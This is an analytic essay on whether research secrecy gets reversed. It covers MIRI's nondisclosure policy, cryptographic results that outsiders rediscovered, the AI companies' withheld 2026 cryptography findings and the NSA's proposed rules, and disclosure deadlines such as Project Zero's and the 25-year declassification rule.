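In November 2018, MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares, announced in *2018 Update* that most of the group's research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Most results would stay inside MIRI unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific benefit for safety. Axios, in *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018), called this the most extreme reaction it had seen to worries about publishing dangerous AI research. Jack Clark of OpenAI thought the step was useful, if only because it would generate data about the consequences.

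Soares worried that insights about alignment might also help people build more powerful AI, and he thought this was very hard to predict. In his view, MIRI should publish as widely as possible if its work was like interval arithmetic, which replaces each number in a calculation with an upper and a lower bound. This shows how large the error could be but doesn't make the computer any faster. If the work was more like probability theory, which can't sort pictures of cats on its own but was central to the discovery of the machine learning methods that can, publishing might do harm, and it could take years to find out. He therefore favoured caution and "potentially very long delays".

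Soares also argued that secrecy helped researchers think. Many of them avoided ideas whose consequences they hadn't worked out, because an idea about alignment might also help someone build dangerous AI. At MIRI's closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared, researchers reported that they could think more freely and their brainstorming went further. Under the new policy, they could share an idea with colleagues first and worry about its danger only before making it public. Soares thought this helped even when the worry later looked silly. He relied on researchers' accounts of their own thinking and didn't compare the results of closed and open work.

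Some of his reasons had nothing to do with danger. He compared MIRI's unfinished ideas to the notebooks of the physicist Michael Faraday, which were much less useful to other scientists than the equations James Clerk Maxwell later drew from them. Explaining half-formed ideas would also take time away from research. So even a result found to be harmless would not have been published unless somebody thought it worth writing up.

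Soares expected the policy to make it harder to hire, raise money and get useful criticism, and he considered these drawbacks substantial. Ben Pace, commenting on Bensinger's *On MIRI's new research directions* (2018), called secrecy by default a very bad strategy for outreach and for building the field. Soares had already written that MIRI was leaving outreach to others.

### How MIRI meant to decide what to release

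MIRI had also been careful before 2018. Anna Salamon, a board member whom Soares quoted, recalled that it had tried "paranoidly" to make sure that logical induction wasn't dangerous before releasing it. Logical induction is a theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved or disproved. In that case MIRI only had to satisfy itself that the result was safe, whereas after 2018 even a safe result usually needed an argument for releasing it.

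Soares expected MIRI to make better decisions later about what to share and with whom. He acknowledged that waiting would leave others less time to build on a result, and that someone might waste effort rediscovering it. But he set no date for reviewing the withheld results or the policy.

MIRI's policy allowed exceptions. Evan Hubinger wrote in *What I'll be doing at MIRI* that he and MIRI had agreed to exempt his research agenda. A commenter on the post wrote that if everyone on a project thought the work should obviously be public, it should be published without much bureaucracy. This would make uncontroversial work easy to publish, but one uneasy colleague would be enough to make a project controversial, which is the same problem as giving every reviewer a veto.

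### The private programme fails

MIRI's main private research began in 2017, and Soares described it only in outline. MIRI was looking for a new foundation for AI that would be easier to understand and align than gradient descent, the method of repeated small adjustments that trains modern neural networks. Soares wrote that nobody involved expected the research to end soon.

Two years later, MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) reported that the project had "largely failed". Soares and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in the project to make it their main effort. Soares wasn't sure whether the cause was MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or the theory itself. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the work and others turned to different experiments.

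In 2018, Soares predicted that secrecy would significantly speed up MIRI's research. One reason he gave for losing hope in 2020 was that the work was moving too slowly. This doesn't show that secrecy slowed the research, because nobody ran the same programme in the open for comparison, and Soares was judging its speed against how soon he expected dangerous AI.

The failure did not end the policy. MIRI wrote in the same update that it also kept most of its other research private by default, and warned that its published work was unrepresentative. That work included Cartesian frames, a way of modelling agents without assuming a fixed boundary between agent and environment, and infra-Bayesianism, a framework for reasoning when the truth may lie outside all the hypotheses being considered. MIRI did not say it had ever withheld either, so there is no basis for counting them as reversals.

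MIRI supported the 2017 research on a smaller scale in 2021 and 2022. In 2023 it shifted its priorities to policy and public communication, hoping for an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans. In January 2023, *Has private AGI research made independent safety research* still described MIRI's research as nondisclosed by default, more than four years after MIRI announced that policy.

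MIRI does not appear to have published a formal review of the policy or announced its end, though it may have done either privately. The data Clark hoped for therefore consist mostly of what people who worked there have chosen to say.

### What it was like to work under the rules

*Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Kwa, 2023), a written dialogue with colleagues, gives the most detailed account. Kwa joined a small MIRI team in September 2022, with Soares as an occasional mentor. Team members needed Soares's approval to share ideas that came from him outside the team, but they could decide for themselves whether to share their own.

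The team found it hard to tell the two kinds apart. Their goal was to learn how Soares thought, so almost any idea they had might have come partly from him. Before sharing one, they would have had to discuss at length which other ideas it came from. Kwa said this discouraged them from sharing anything. Government staff who draw on classified sources at least have markings and guides to follow.

Soares also kept most of his detailed ideas from the team itself. According to Kwa, he thought the team was so unlikely to succeed that sharing the ideas wasn't worth the risk.

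Kwa concluded that the team had been "overly cautious". He thought there was too little evidence for the fear that Soares and Yudkowsky's way of thinking would spread through other alignment researchers to OpenAI and speed up its work. He suggested that the team could have worked openly until it started to get impressive results, and only then made its work private. When the team did discuss its work with another researcher, that researcher pointed out so many problems that Kwa said he would have left the project earlier if he had heard them sooner.

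Jeremy Gillen, who joined the team in 2023, found the same rules "basically reasonable". He agreed that the project had failed to solve any part of alignment, but said he had learned more in six months than in any other period of his life.

Abram Demski lost his job in 2024 when MIRI closed its Agent Foundations team, which worked on the theory of how AI systems reason and make decisions. He wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that highly secretive work had left him somewhat burned out. He still thought some research should be secret, but it seemed to him that the lack of feedback slowed it down significantly, though he noted that some people at MIRI disagreed.

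Demski also recalled an assumption that "something would happen" if MIRI came up with a good enough result, though it was never clear to him what. If a senior researcher didn't know what would follow a success, the policy can't have had a trigger for reconsidering secrecy that staff generally understood.

Some of the secrecy began before the announcement. Jessica Taylor, who worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, wrote in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* that researchers were told not to ask each other what they were working on, because someone on a secret project might have to reveal that it existed. Instead, they were supposed to talk to an executive, who could connect people doing similar work.

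In the debate over Taylor's account, someone with less direct knowledge suggested that many researchers liked this policy because saying nothing was simpler than keeping track of what they were free to say. Taylor answered that the policy was mandatory. Both could be right, since people can like a mandatory rule. But if silence was easier, researchers would also have been less likely to ask for permission to publish.

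### Failures that outsiders couldn't study

*A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* complained that in some research areas nobody really knew what MIRI had tried, or how it had failed or succeeded. It called MIRI's secrecy understandable and acknowledged that Yudkowsky had pointed to some published papers as failures, but its author knew of no detailed post-mortems. Other researchers therefore had to either trust MIRI's judgement or risk repeating its mistakes.

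The same author thought people were afraid to propose unusual ideas because they imagined MIRI had already tried them and kept the failure secret. If so, secrecy about failures can discourage people from trying untested ideas.

MIRI published some general lessons, including Soares's three possible causes of failure. But he was unsure of the cause, and with the unpublished details an outsider might have been able to tell whether the theory was wrong or MIRI had only carried it out badly.

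### Conjecture's written policy

Conjecture, an AI safety company, also made nondisclosure its default and required an internal review of anything it shared. Members of its team had found information hazards hard to handle at EleutherAI, an open-source research community. In July 2022 Conjecture published its rules as the *Internal Infohazard Policy*, an attempt to turn years of general discussion about such hazards into something that organisations and individuals could follow. The company hoped that publishing the policy would make it more accountable and help organisations work together.

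One reader understood Conjecture's policy to leave most judgements to project leads and a coordinator, except on a short list of topics the company presumed to be hazardous. On that reading, a researcher who wanted to publish something at least knew whom to ask, though this didn't help with results that nobody asked about.

Conjecture later changed its research direction, and many of its researchers who studied the inner workings of neural networks left. The company does not appear to have announced whether it kept the policy, or what happened to any results it had withheld.

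Anthropic has taken a case-by-case approach. According to a statement quoted in *What organizations other than Conjecture have esp public*, the company considers no research area automatically safe to publish. It weighs each release's expected safety benefit against the risk of speeding up AI progress, and has a formal review procedure for difficult cases. Anthropic must therefore decide on every proposed release, but a shelved project may never be proposed.

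### Who releases a failed result?

Researchers usually want credit for a successful project and may press for permission to publish it, but there may be nobody to press for publishing a failed one. MIRI usually required a specific expected benefit for safety before releasing a result, and it is hard to name one for an idea that didn't work. Writing up a failure also takes time, and the people who understand it may have moved on.

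Suppose an approach takes one researcher two years to try, and five people elsewhere each have a 20% chance of trying it if they don't know that it failed. A write-up would take a month and save those five people a total of two years of work on average, 24 times as long as it took to write. But the group that failed would do all the writing and save no time itself, so it could easily never publish the result, without anyone deciding to withhold it.

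Kwa wrote in a 2023 account that, after a year without impressive results, he was less concerned about sharing most things. But he kept parts of the account vague, partly because he was unsure how much Soares would think was all right to share.

There can be good reasons to keep a failed project secret. A method that doesn't make AI safer might still make it more powerful. If a sound idea failed because of poor execution, a write-up could help a more capable group make it work. Some of MIRI's staff were still trying to rescue the 2017 research after Soares gave up on it, so its continued secrecy isn't proof of neglect.

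But Soares had written in 2018 that MIRI's theoretical work would be less likely to influence how people built artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, if existing methods were already close to producing it. Secrecy would matter less in that case, though he didn't want a policy that was safe only if AGI was near. By the autumn of 2023, most of MIRI's researchers expected AGI in under ten years, and GPT-4 had made some of them think it more plausible that developers could build it with few or no new algorithms. By Soares's reasoning, this weakened the case for keeping the old research private. MIRI does not appear to have said whether it reconsidered.

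## Does independent discovery end secrecy? The case of cryptography

Someone outside MIRI may one day have the same ideas and publish them, and MIRI's decision to keep them private would then matter little. Critics of secrecy often argue that most scientific secrets end this way. Cryptography, the science of making and breaking codes, is a good test of this argument, because governments have withheld important results in it since the 1970s and outsiders have rediscovered several of them.

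Those outsiders made the techniques public, but the original holders stayed silent about their own work for years afterwards. The argument came up again in 2026 over weaknesses that two AI companies found separately and are both keeping secret.

### Public-key cryptography, 1970 to 1997

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. Public-key cryptography removes that need. Each person publishes one key, which anyone can use to encrypt messages to them, and keeps private a second key that decrypts those messages.

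James Ellis of GCHQ, Britain's code-breaking agency, conceived the idea of public-key cryptography around 1970. In 1973 his colleague Clifford Cocks devised the method later called RSA, and Malcolm Williamson soon worked out a way for two people to agree on a key over an open line. GCHQ classified all of this work. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the general idea in 1976, and three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology announced RSA in 1977.

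GCHQ did not acknowledge its own discoveries until December 1997 (Ivezic, 2026, *The Coming CRQC Blackout*), a month after Ellis died.

For those last twenty years the technique was public. Students learned it from textbooks, and companies built internet commerce on it. GCHQ was hiding only that it had discovered it first. That can be worth hiding, because rivals could learn from it how far ahead the agency was and perhaps what it could read. But this reason must have been weak by the 1990s, when the work was more than twenty years old. The discovery was still a deep secret in Pozen's sense, so no outsider knew to ask for its release, and the three employees with the most to gain from disclosure were not allowed to talk.

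The 1997 announcement did reverse the secrecy decision. It gave the inventors credit and historians a better account, but cryptographers gained almost nothing they could use.

### Differential cryptanalysis, 1974 to 1994

IBM researchers discovered differential cryptanalysis in 1974 while designing the cipher that became the US government's Data Encryption Standard (DES). An attacker using this technique encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and compares the results. In a weak cipher, some differences between the results appear more often than others, and the pattern reveals parts of the key. IBM strengthened the tables that DES uses to scramble data so that the cipher would resist the attack. Then, at the NSA's request, it kept the technique secret.

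Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, working in Israel, rediscovered differential cryptanalysis in the late 1980s and published it in 1990. They noticed that DES resisted it much better than some other ciphers did. In 1994 Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers of DES, confirmed that the company had already known about the technique when designing the cipher.

Secrecy did more harm here than in the GCHQ case. For about sixteen years, the NSA knew about this attack while people designing other ciphers did not know they had to defend against it. The NSA breaks codes as well as protecting them, so the technique was also useful to it, and precaution was probably not the only motive for keeping it secret.

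Confirmation came four years after rediscovery, a much shorter delay than GCHQ's. One possible reason is that IBM had something to gain. Critics had long suspected the NSA of planting a weakness in DES, and the confirmation showed that the changes they distrusted had made DES stronger.

The table lists separately how long outsiders took to find each result and how long the holder then took to release its own version. It includes a 2026 case in which Google withheld some quantum computing designs.

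| Result | Found in secret | Found in public | Holder's release | Gap between the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idea of public-key cryptography | About 1970 | 1976 | 1997 | 21 years |
| RSA | 1973 | 1977 | 1997 | 20 years |
| Differential cryptanalysis | 1974 | 1990 | 1994 | 4 years |
| Google's quantum circuits | 2025 | June 2026 | Still unpublished in September 2026 | At least 3 months |

We can't tell from these cases how often outsiders discover secrets, because the table would not include any that are still kept.

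### Attempts to restrain the outsiders

The US government also tried to slow the outsiders down. Academic cryptography grew quickly in the late 1970s, and the NSA feared that open research would damage its work. In 1981, a study group of academics and officials recommended a compromise in which researchers could send papers to the NSA before publication. The agency could ask for changes, but authors could refuse. The arrangement covered only people who chose to take part, and it gave the NSA no control over two mathematicians in Israel.

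Export controls, which had legal force, treated strong encryption programs as munitions and required a licence to send them abroad. The methods were already in print, so the controls restricted products rather than secrets, but they met the same difficulty because programmers in other countries could read the papers and write the software themselves. Phil Zimmermann released a strong encryption program, PGP, in 1991, and copies soon spread overseas. The government moved most civilian encryption to the Commerce Department's lighter controls in 1996 and dropped most of the remaining limits in 2000. The controls therefore lasted about nine years after strong encryption became available to anyone with an internet connection.

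*The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* (Castro, 2026) also discusses the Clipper Chip, which the Clinton administration proposed in 1993. The chip would have encrypted communications while government agencies held keys to decrypt them. The computer scientist Matt Blaze found a serious flaw in it, and the administration eventually gave up the plan. The chip's cipher was secret until the government declassified it in 1998. No outsider had published it by then, so cryptographic secrets can end without being rediscovered.

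Castro's other example is a random number generator that the NSA had influenced and the US standards agency, NIST, had approved. In 2007, two Microsoft researchers showed that whoever chose the generator's constants could have built in a back door, but they could not prove that anyone had. NIST withdrew the standard only after Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013 made the warning hard to ignore.

### Google's circuits, matched in two months

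Of the four cases, Google's had the fastest rediscovery and is the best documented. It concerns Shor's algorithm, which a large enough quantum computer could use to break much of today's encryption. Nobody has built such a machine, so researchers estimate how big it would have to be.

In 2025 Craig Gidney, a researcher at Google, found a way to perform one of the algorithm's main steps with far fewer resources. He had published similar improvements before, because defenders need to know what resources an attack would take. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (Gidney, 2026), he wrote that this time he met "pushback on the wisdom of publishing." If quantum computers were only a few years away, some companies might not replace their encryption in time, and the details could help attackers more than defenders.

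Google's team compromised by publishing how large a quantum computer the attack would need but not the circuits, the sequences of operations that carry it out (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026, *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*). They estimated that the attack would take fewer than half a million physical qubits (the basic units of a quantum computer), nearly twenty times fewer than earlier work had suggested. They supported this estimate with a zero-knowledge proof, which lets anyone check that a claim is true without learning why it is true. They argued that it had become prudent to stop publishing the details of better quantum attacks.

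Google's paper came out at the end of March. On 1 June, *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026), by a researcher in France, presented circuits that did about the same job. They needed around 1.5% more qubits than Google's but between 6.5% and 10% fewer of the most resource-intensive operations.

Gidney congratulated Schrottenloher and explained why the secret had been so easy to rediscover. Four months before the March paper, the team had published a trick for multiplying numbers in less space, as part of work on a different algorithm. The hidden circuits used the same trick, and Schrottenloher had read the earlier paper. Keeping the circuits secret would have meant keeping related results secret too, which is also how classified documents accumulate.

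Gidney thought the proof would have failed anyway, because announcing a hidden solution attracts people to the problem. Quantum computing is such a small field that publicity could multiply the number of people working on the problem a hundredfold. People also find a problem easier once they know it has a solution, and a thief or a hostile government learns from the announcement whom to target. Researchers also found bugs in Google's code that let them forge a proof. According to Ivezic, a forged proof purported to show a circuit that used none of the resource-intensive operations.

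The publicity attracted competitors. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) describes a public contest in which more than 100 people, working with AI agents, tried to improve the same kind of circuit. By 26 July, their best design scored less than half of Google's on a measure that multiplies qubits by resource-intensive operations, where lower is better. The two designs do slightly different jobs, so the comparison is rough.

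Gidney, the original author of Google's circuit, concluded in June that "we should just publish openly." In September Long and colleagues still described the circuit as unpublished, although outsiders had better designs by then and there was almost nothing left to protect. It may have stayed unpublished because releasing it would have brought almost no benefit.

Ivezic, a consultant who advises organisations on replacing their encryption, expected lawyers and security officials to draw a different lesson from the one Gidney drew. Google had given outsiders a target, precise numbers and earlier papers to work from, and a laboratory that announced nothing would give them none of these. He therefore thought companies would move towards silence, and that the government might eventually order it.

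### The findings of 2026

AI companies were still publishing attacks on ciphers that summer. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a July post on a cryptography blog, discussed a new Anthropic attack on AES, one of the world's most widely used ciphers. The attack worked only on a weakened version with fewer rounds of scrambling. Researchers usually study a cipher this way when nobody can break the full version.

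By then Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google were also privately telling the NSA and a federal AI testing centre that they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption, according to VandeHei. They had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work. The government asked the companies to pause, and Anthropic reportedly did so in October and Google in November.

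The public learned of the findings on 2 December, when the NSA and two other federal offices announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use." The offices added that there was no immediate and widespread threat, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). The NSA urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to resist quantum computers. It also warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data, hoping to read it later.

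Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed the next day that the discovery was new and valid. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, had learned of it from the Americans through classified channels. He told journalists that questions about who had made the discovery and why the details were secret were "for NSA," according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026).

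In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and its rival OpenAI said that their researchers had separately found the cryptographic weaknesses while testing unreleased models and had promptly told the government. They did not name any algorithm. They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

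Anthropic did publish some of its work on cryptography. On 30 November, weeks after its research had reportedly paused, it released papers on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind several of the new post-quantum standards. It had first shown the results to outside cryptographers and the government. The joint statement describes the withheld weaknesses as unrelated to those papers, so Anthropic seems to have judged the two sets of results separately.

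The two companies' discoveries did not end the secrecy, because both companies told only the government. In the 1970s the NSA and IBM both knew about differential cryptanalysis, but the public did not learn of it until Biham and Shamir published it. A second discovery makes a result public only if the second discoverer is willing and free to publish it.

### The NSA's proposed rules

The NSA is considering rules that would leave fewer American researchers free to publish. Reuters described three proposals, citing two people familiar with the matter, in a story carried by Geo News (*US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, 2026). People in the AI industry would need government security clearances for sensitive cryptography work. Companies would have to limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses in encryption algorithms. The NSA might also require a first look at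 any significant findings in AI-backed code-breaking.

The agency has shown the proposals to AI companies. Reuters could not determine whether the proposals would become formal requirements, who would enforce them or how widely they would apply. The government often requires contractors to hold clearances but has rarely used clearances to restrict theoretical science. Doing so now would impose the strictest US limits on cryptographic technology since the 1990s.

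The first look resembles the 1981 arrangement, except that researchers could ignore the NSA's advice then. Clearances would go further, because they would limit who may do the research at all, whereas a patent secrecy order applies to an invention already made. One of Reuters' sources said some foreign cryptographers might even have their own work classified and lose access to it. Classification would also change who could reverse a decision to keep research secret, since a company cannot publish classified work without the government's agreement.

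VandeHei reports that the NSA already examines unreleased AI models more closely than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. If so, outsiders who count cases of withheld AI work are missing some of them.

### The case for waiting and the case against

On a podcast on 6 December, OpenAI's Sam Altman said the government was right to decide how companies verify and release cryptographic findings, and who sees them and when. He called cryptography "such a huge national security issue" that he expected officials to set the rules, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI’s Altman says US government to oversee cryptography*. He knew of no immediate crisis, but he expected models around the world to find serious flaws in current systems and thought replacing those systems would be hard.

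Altman's forecast is the main reason both to hurry the replacement and to doubt that secrecy will last. Christopher Soghoian, an independent cybersecurity expert, told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math" and that foreign companies would freely do the research that Americans could not.

Past cases support Soghoian's point about the limits of national control. American researchers published what Britain had kept secret, Israeli researchers published what IBM and the NSA had concealed, and a French researcher matched a result Google had withheld. But this does not settle whether to delay publication, because secrecy that is bound to fail can still be useful if it lasts until defenders have changed their systems.

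Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose that five foreign groups could find one of the withheld weaknesses, and that each has a 10% chance of doing so in any year, independently of the others. The chance that none of them has found it after t years is

0.9^(5t)

Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, about half a year after their statement. The chance that the secret holds until then is 77%. Britain wants its highest-priority systems moved by the end of 2030, and the chance that the secret holds that long is 12%. US agencies have until 2035, and the chance of keeping the secret for nine years is below 1%. The later figures are probably too high, because the annual chance of discovery would presumably rise as AI models improve. On these assumptions, secrecy protects organisations that move within months but does little for those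 that take the full time allowed.

Biham, Shamir and Schrottenloher published what they found, so the holders of the secret knew it was out. A foreign intelligence service would keep such a discovery to itself, and American officials could go on protecting a weakness for years after an adversary had started using it, when only the defenders would still be unaware of it.

Castro works for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank. He argues that restricting the search for flaws would leave American consumers, businesses and the government more exposed. His historical examples support outside scrutiny of government designs more than they support publishing new attacks immediately. He wants open research combined with responsible disclosure, which normally means giving people time to fix a flaw before describing it in public.

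The companies seem to agree with much of this. In their statement, they describe trying to break cryptography as best practice, because systems earn trust by surviving such attempts. They also cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. By that reasoning, the pause does harm that withholding the findings does not, because it leaves some of the best tools for testing new algorithms idle while the world is moving to them. One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic had lost nearly two months, and noted that some estimates place Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones.

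Officials have a stronger case for withholding the methods than for stopping the research, but a laboratory that finds more weaknesses also has more for a spy to steal. If the government doubts that AI companies can protect their files, only a pause would ensure that there is nothing new to steal.

Silence can also do harm. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) wrote that the experts who knew the details were, as he understood it, sworn to secrecy, and that everyone else had only fragments of information. He feared a rushed upgrade that would cost more than a planned one and might take down important systems. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the warnings and that the issue was a strategic priority rather than an emergency. Joyce may well be right, but outsiders can't check this without the details.

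Soghoian wants the government to brief cryptographers and let them talk, and he wants NIST rather than the NSA to speak for the government. He also asks whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses. If it did know, the recent discoveries would be another rediscovery of a government secret, and the secrecy could have begun long before 2026. There is no public evidence either way.

### What would count as a reversal

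By 7 December, neither Anthropic, OpenAI nor the government had announced a release date or what would trigger a review. In their joint statement, the two companies explain what they are withholding but give no condition for publishing it. Their early 2027 target is for migrating their own systems. They also consulted the government closely on "what to disclose and when," and have not explained whether they could publish over its objections.

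If the companies published their methods after migrating in 2027, that would be a quick reversal by the standards of this field. Naming the affected algorithms without explaining the attacks would be a partial release. Permission to resume research would end the moratorium but would not reverse the secrecy. If a foreign team published the same weaknesses first, that would be an independent discovery, and a later confirmation from Anthropic or OpenAI would be a reversal like GCHQ's in 1997.

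Migrating to a new cipher would remove only part of the danger, because it would protect later messages but not those an adversary had recorded before the switch. If any of the weaknesses could help someone read old recordings, publishing the method would still do harm in 2028 or 2035, and officials would have a legitimate reason to refuse. That reason would weaken as the recorded secrets became outdated, but there is no obvious date when that would happen.

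The companies have also made the delay difficult to measure. In April Anthropic published hashes of the software flaws it was withholding, so that outsiders could later confirm what it had known. The joint statement contains nothing similar, and the companies are keeping their exact discovery timelines secret. In 1997 GCHQ could at least show when it had made its discoveries. Unless Anthropic and OpenAI release their timelines, outsiders will not be able to tell how long the secret lasted.

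## Do expiry dates and outside reviewers make secrecy reversible?

Anthropic and OpenAI set no date for publishing the cryptographic weaknesses they found in 2026, though researchers who find flaws in other companies' software often do. In coordinated disclosure, the finder privately tells the software's maker about a flaw and publishes the details later, usually after a fixed period that gives the maker time to write a fix. The US government has a similar rule for its classified records, with a period of 25 years, and both practices are old enough to have a track record.

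### Deadlines for software flaws

Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, publishes unusually good data on its disclosure deadlines. Before the deadlines, its researchers had spent more than a decade letting software makers choose when to release details of a flaw. Many fixes took over six months, and the makers never fixed some flaws.

From 2021 until November 2026, Project Zero followed its *90+30 policy*, which gave software makers 90 days to fix a flaw. It published the flaw 30 days after the fix if the maker met the deadline, and on day 90 if the maker did not. A maker that was nearly finished could ask for up to 14 more days.

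In an FAQ with figures up to July 2025, Project Zero (2019) counts 1,927 flaws since it began offering makers an extra 14 days to release a fix. Makers fixed 85% of the flaws within 90 days and another 12% in the extra time. Project Zero published the remaining 60, about 3%, before users had a fix.

Makers fixed flaws much faster than they had before the deadlines, but the deadlines may not explain all of the improvement. Project Zero acknowledges that some makers prioritized its reports over those without a deadline, so other fixes may have taken longer.

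Project Zero gains little from keeping a flaw secret, which makes it easier to stick to its deadline for publishing. It had extended that deadline for only 10 of 2,103 flaws, and it lists them all publicly. The longest extension was for Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in the design of most modern processors, which it published after 216 days.

Since 2025 Project Zero has also listed the flaws it is still withholding. Its *Reporting Transparency* page gives the maker, the product and the day the deadline expires, but doesn't describe the flaw. For example, it lists a flaw in Apple's macOS that was reported on 30 October 2026 and is due for publication by 28 January 2027. A similar list of withheld AI research would let outsiders calculate a release rate.

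### How AI changed the deadlines

Silvanovich (2026) reports in *Policy and Disclosure* that Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year. Attackers have AI models too, so they are more likely to find the same flaws. They can also work out what a flaw was almost as soon as they see the fix.

Suppose attackers have a 0.1% chance of finding a flaw on any day, which gives them about a 9% chance of finding it within 90 days. If AI raises the daily chance to 1%, they have about a 60% chance of finding it within 90 days and a 26% chance within 30. Long secrecy then protects users much less than it used to. But a shorter deadline for publishing flaws only helps if software makers fix them sooner, because publishing an unfixed flaw reveals it to every attacker.

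On 13 November 2026, Project Zero announced that it would publish flaws a set number of days after reporting them, whether or not the maker had fixed them. The period is currently 90 days and will fall to 60 in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028. Project Zero also dropped the extra 14 days and the 30-day wait after a fix, partly because it could no longer negotiate with makers over so many flaws.

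Project Zero is shortening the period gradually because the makers it consulted were worried about a sudden change. They feared it would expose unfixed flaws and draw effort away from more serious ones that other people had reported. They also thought that makers who could not meet a deadline might stop trying.

Anthropic uses its Claude models to find flaws in open-source software. Its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the disclosure period from 90 days to 30 for the most serious flaws and 45 for the rest, starting with those Anthropic reports in January 2027. Like Project Zero, Anthropic argues that if one model can find a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too.

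Anthropic had not always met the 90-day deadline, though. Around June 2026, the security company VulnCheck counted ten flaws still unpublished after the deadline, with another 168 due within a month. In November, Anthropic acknowledged that some serious flaws were overdue and gave the software's maintainers 30 more days. That extension was still running in early December.

The volume of reports helps explain the delays. According to its public ledger, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects by 2 November. Maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 and, as far as Anthropic knew, fixed 629, about 12% of the total reported. This rate is not comparable to Project Zero's 97%, because many of the reports were recent and small groups of volunteers maintain a lot of open-source software. But unless maintainers speed up considerably, many flaws would become public under a strict 30-day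 rule before anyone had fixed them.

A 90-day deadline also starts only when the finder reports a flaw. Outside security firms had confirmed 6,009 of Claude's findings as real, but Anthropic had reported only 1,862 of these to maintainers. It had reported another 3,225 findings without that outside check. Some of the roughly 4,100 confirmed but unreported findings may duplicate flaws that other people had already reported, but for the rest, the 90 days had not started.

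### The 25-year rule

Under a rule that President Clinton introduced in 1995, historically valuable US records lose their classification after 25 years unless an agency gets an exemption. The current version, in the White House's *Executive Order 13526 Classified National Security Information* (2010), applies "whether or not the records have been reviewed." The rule does not cover Restricted Data on nuclear weapons.

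The order allows exemptions on nine grounds, such as that release would expose an informant, help someone build weapons of mass destruction or harm US code-making and code-breaking. An agency must apply at least a year ahead, describe the information, explain why it should stay secret and name a new date or event for its release. The appeals panel, ISCAP, can refuse the exemption or choose an earlier date, and the agency can then appeal to the president.

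Exempt records come up for declassification again after 50 years. At that point, only two standard grounds for secrecy remain, the identities of human sources and key design concepts for weapons of mass destruction. Agencies can ask to exempt other information in extraordinary cases. An agency needs the panel's formal approval to keep anything secret beyond 75 years.

An agency can also lose its claim to secrecy by missing a deadline. Many records contain information from more than one agency, and the National Declassification Center asks each of them for a decision. If an agency has not answered within a year, its information in those records is declassified. But a document that a member of the public has requested stays secret if the agency misses its deadline.

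Agencies declassified over one billion pages in roughly the rule's first decade, almost four times as many as in the previous 15 years, according to the Information Security Oversight Office's *Audit of the Withdrawal of Records from Public Access* (2006). infoDOCKET's *National Archives Information Security Oversight Office Releases Annual Report to the President* (2017) reports that agencies still declassified 44 million pages in fiscal year 2016, 43% of the 102 million they reviewed under this rule and two other programmes.

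The rule's deadlines have also slipped. The Information Security Oversight Office (2005) reported that in the autumn of 2004, agencies still had an estimated 155 million pages to review by the end of 2006. They had reviewed 44 million in the previous year, and at that pace the rest would have taken three and a half years. David found in *Can We Finally See Those Records?* that later presidential orders had postponed deadlines and added grounds for exemption, and that relatively few high-level records had reached the public. Page counts may therefore overstate how well the rule works, since one memo to the president can matter more than a million routine pages.

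Declassified pages are not always available to read, either. In 2006 the National Archives had hundreds of millions of them still to process.

Records from 2001 reach the 25-year limit on 31 December 2026, which will test the rule on a subject of great public interest, the September 11 attacks. In its *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026), the Public Interest Declassification Board asks for priority release of two sets of records from the commission that investigated the attacks: a summary of the intelligence that presidents received about al-Qaeda, and 17 interview transcripts. The commission wanted both made public. The board, which advises the president, sees the delay as a sign of wider problems in the system, including a lack of resources.

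### The records that became secret again

Between 1999 and 2006, government agencies had at least 25,315 records removed from the open shelves of the National Archives. The public did not know about the removals until a historian, Matthew Aid, asked why records he expected to find had disappeared. The Archives had made classified agreements with the CIA and the Air Force about how to remove the records.

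Auditors from the Information Security Oversight Office examined 1,353 of the withdrawn records. They concluded that 64% contained information that still met the standard for secrecy, 24% clearly should not have been withdrawn and 12% were questionable. Some of the records contained nothing more sensitive than the name of a 1950s intelligence official whose job the agency had already made public. In one case the CIA withdrew records that had never been secret, to hide which of the missing records concerned it.

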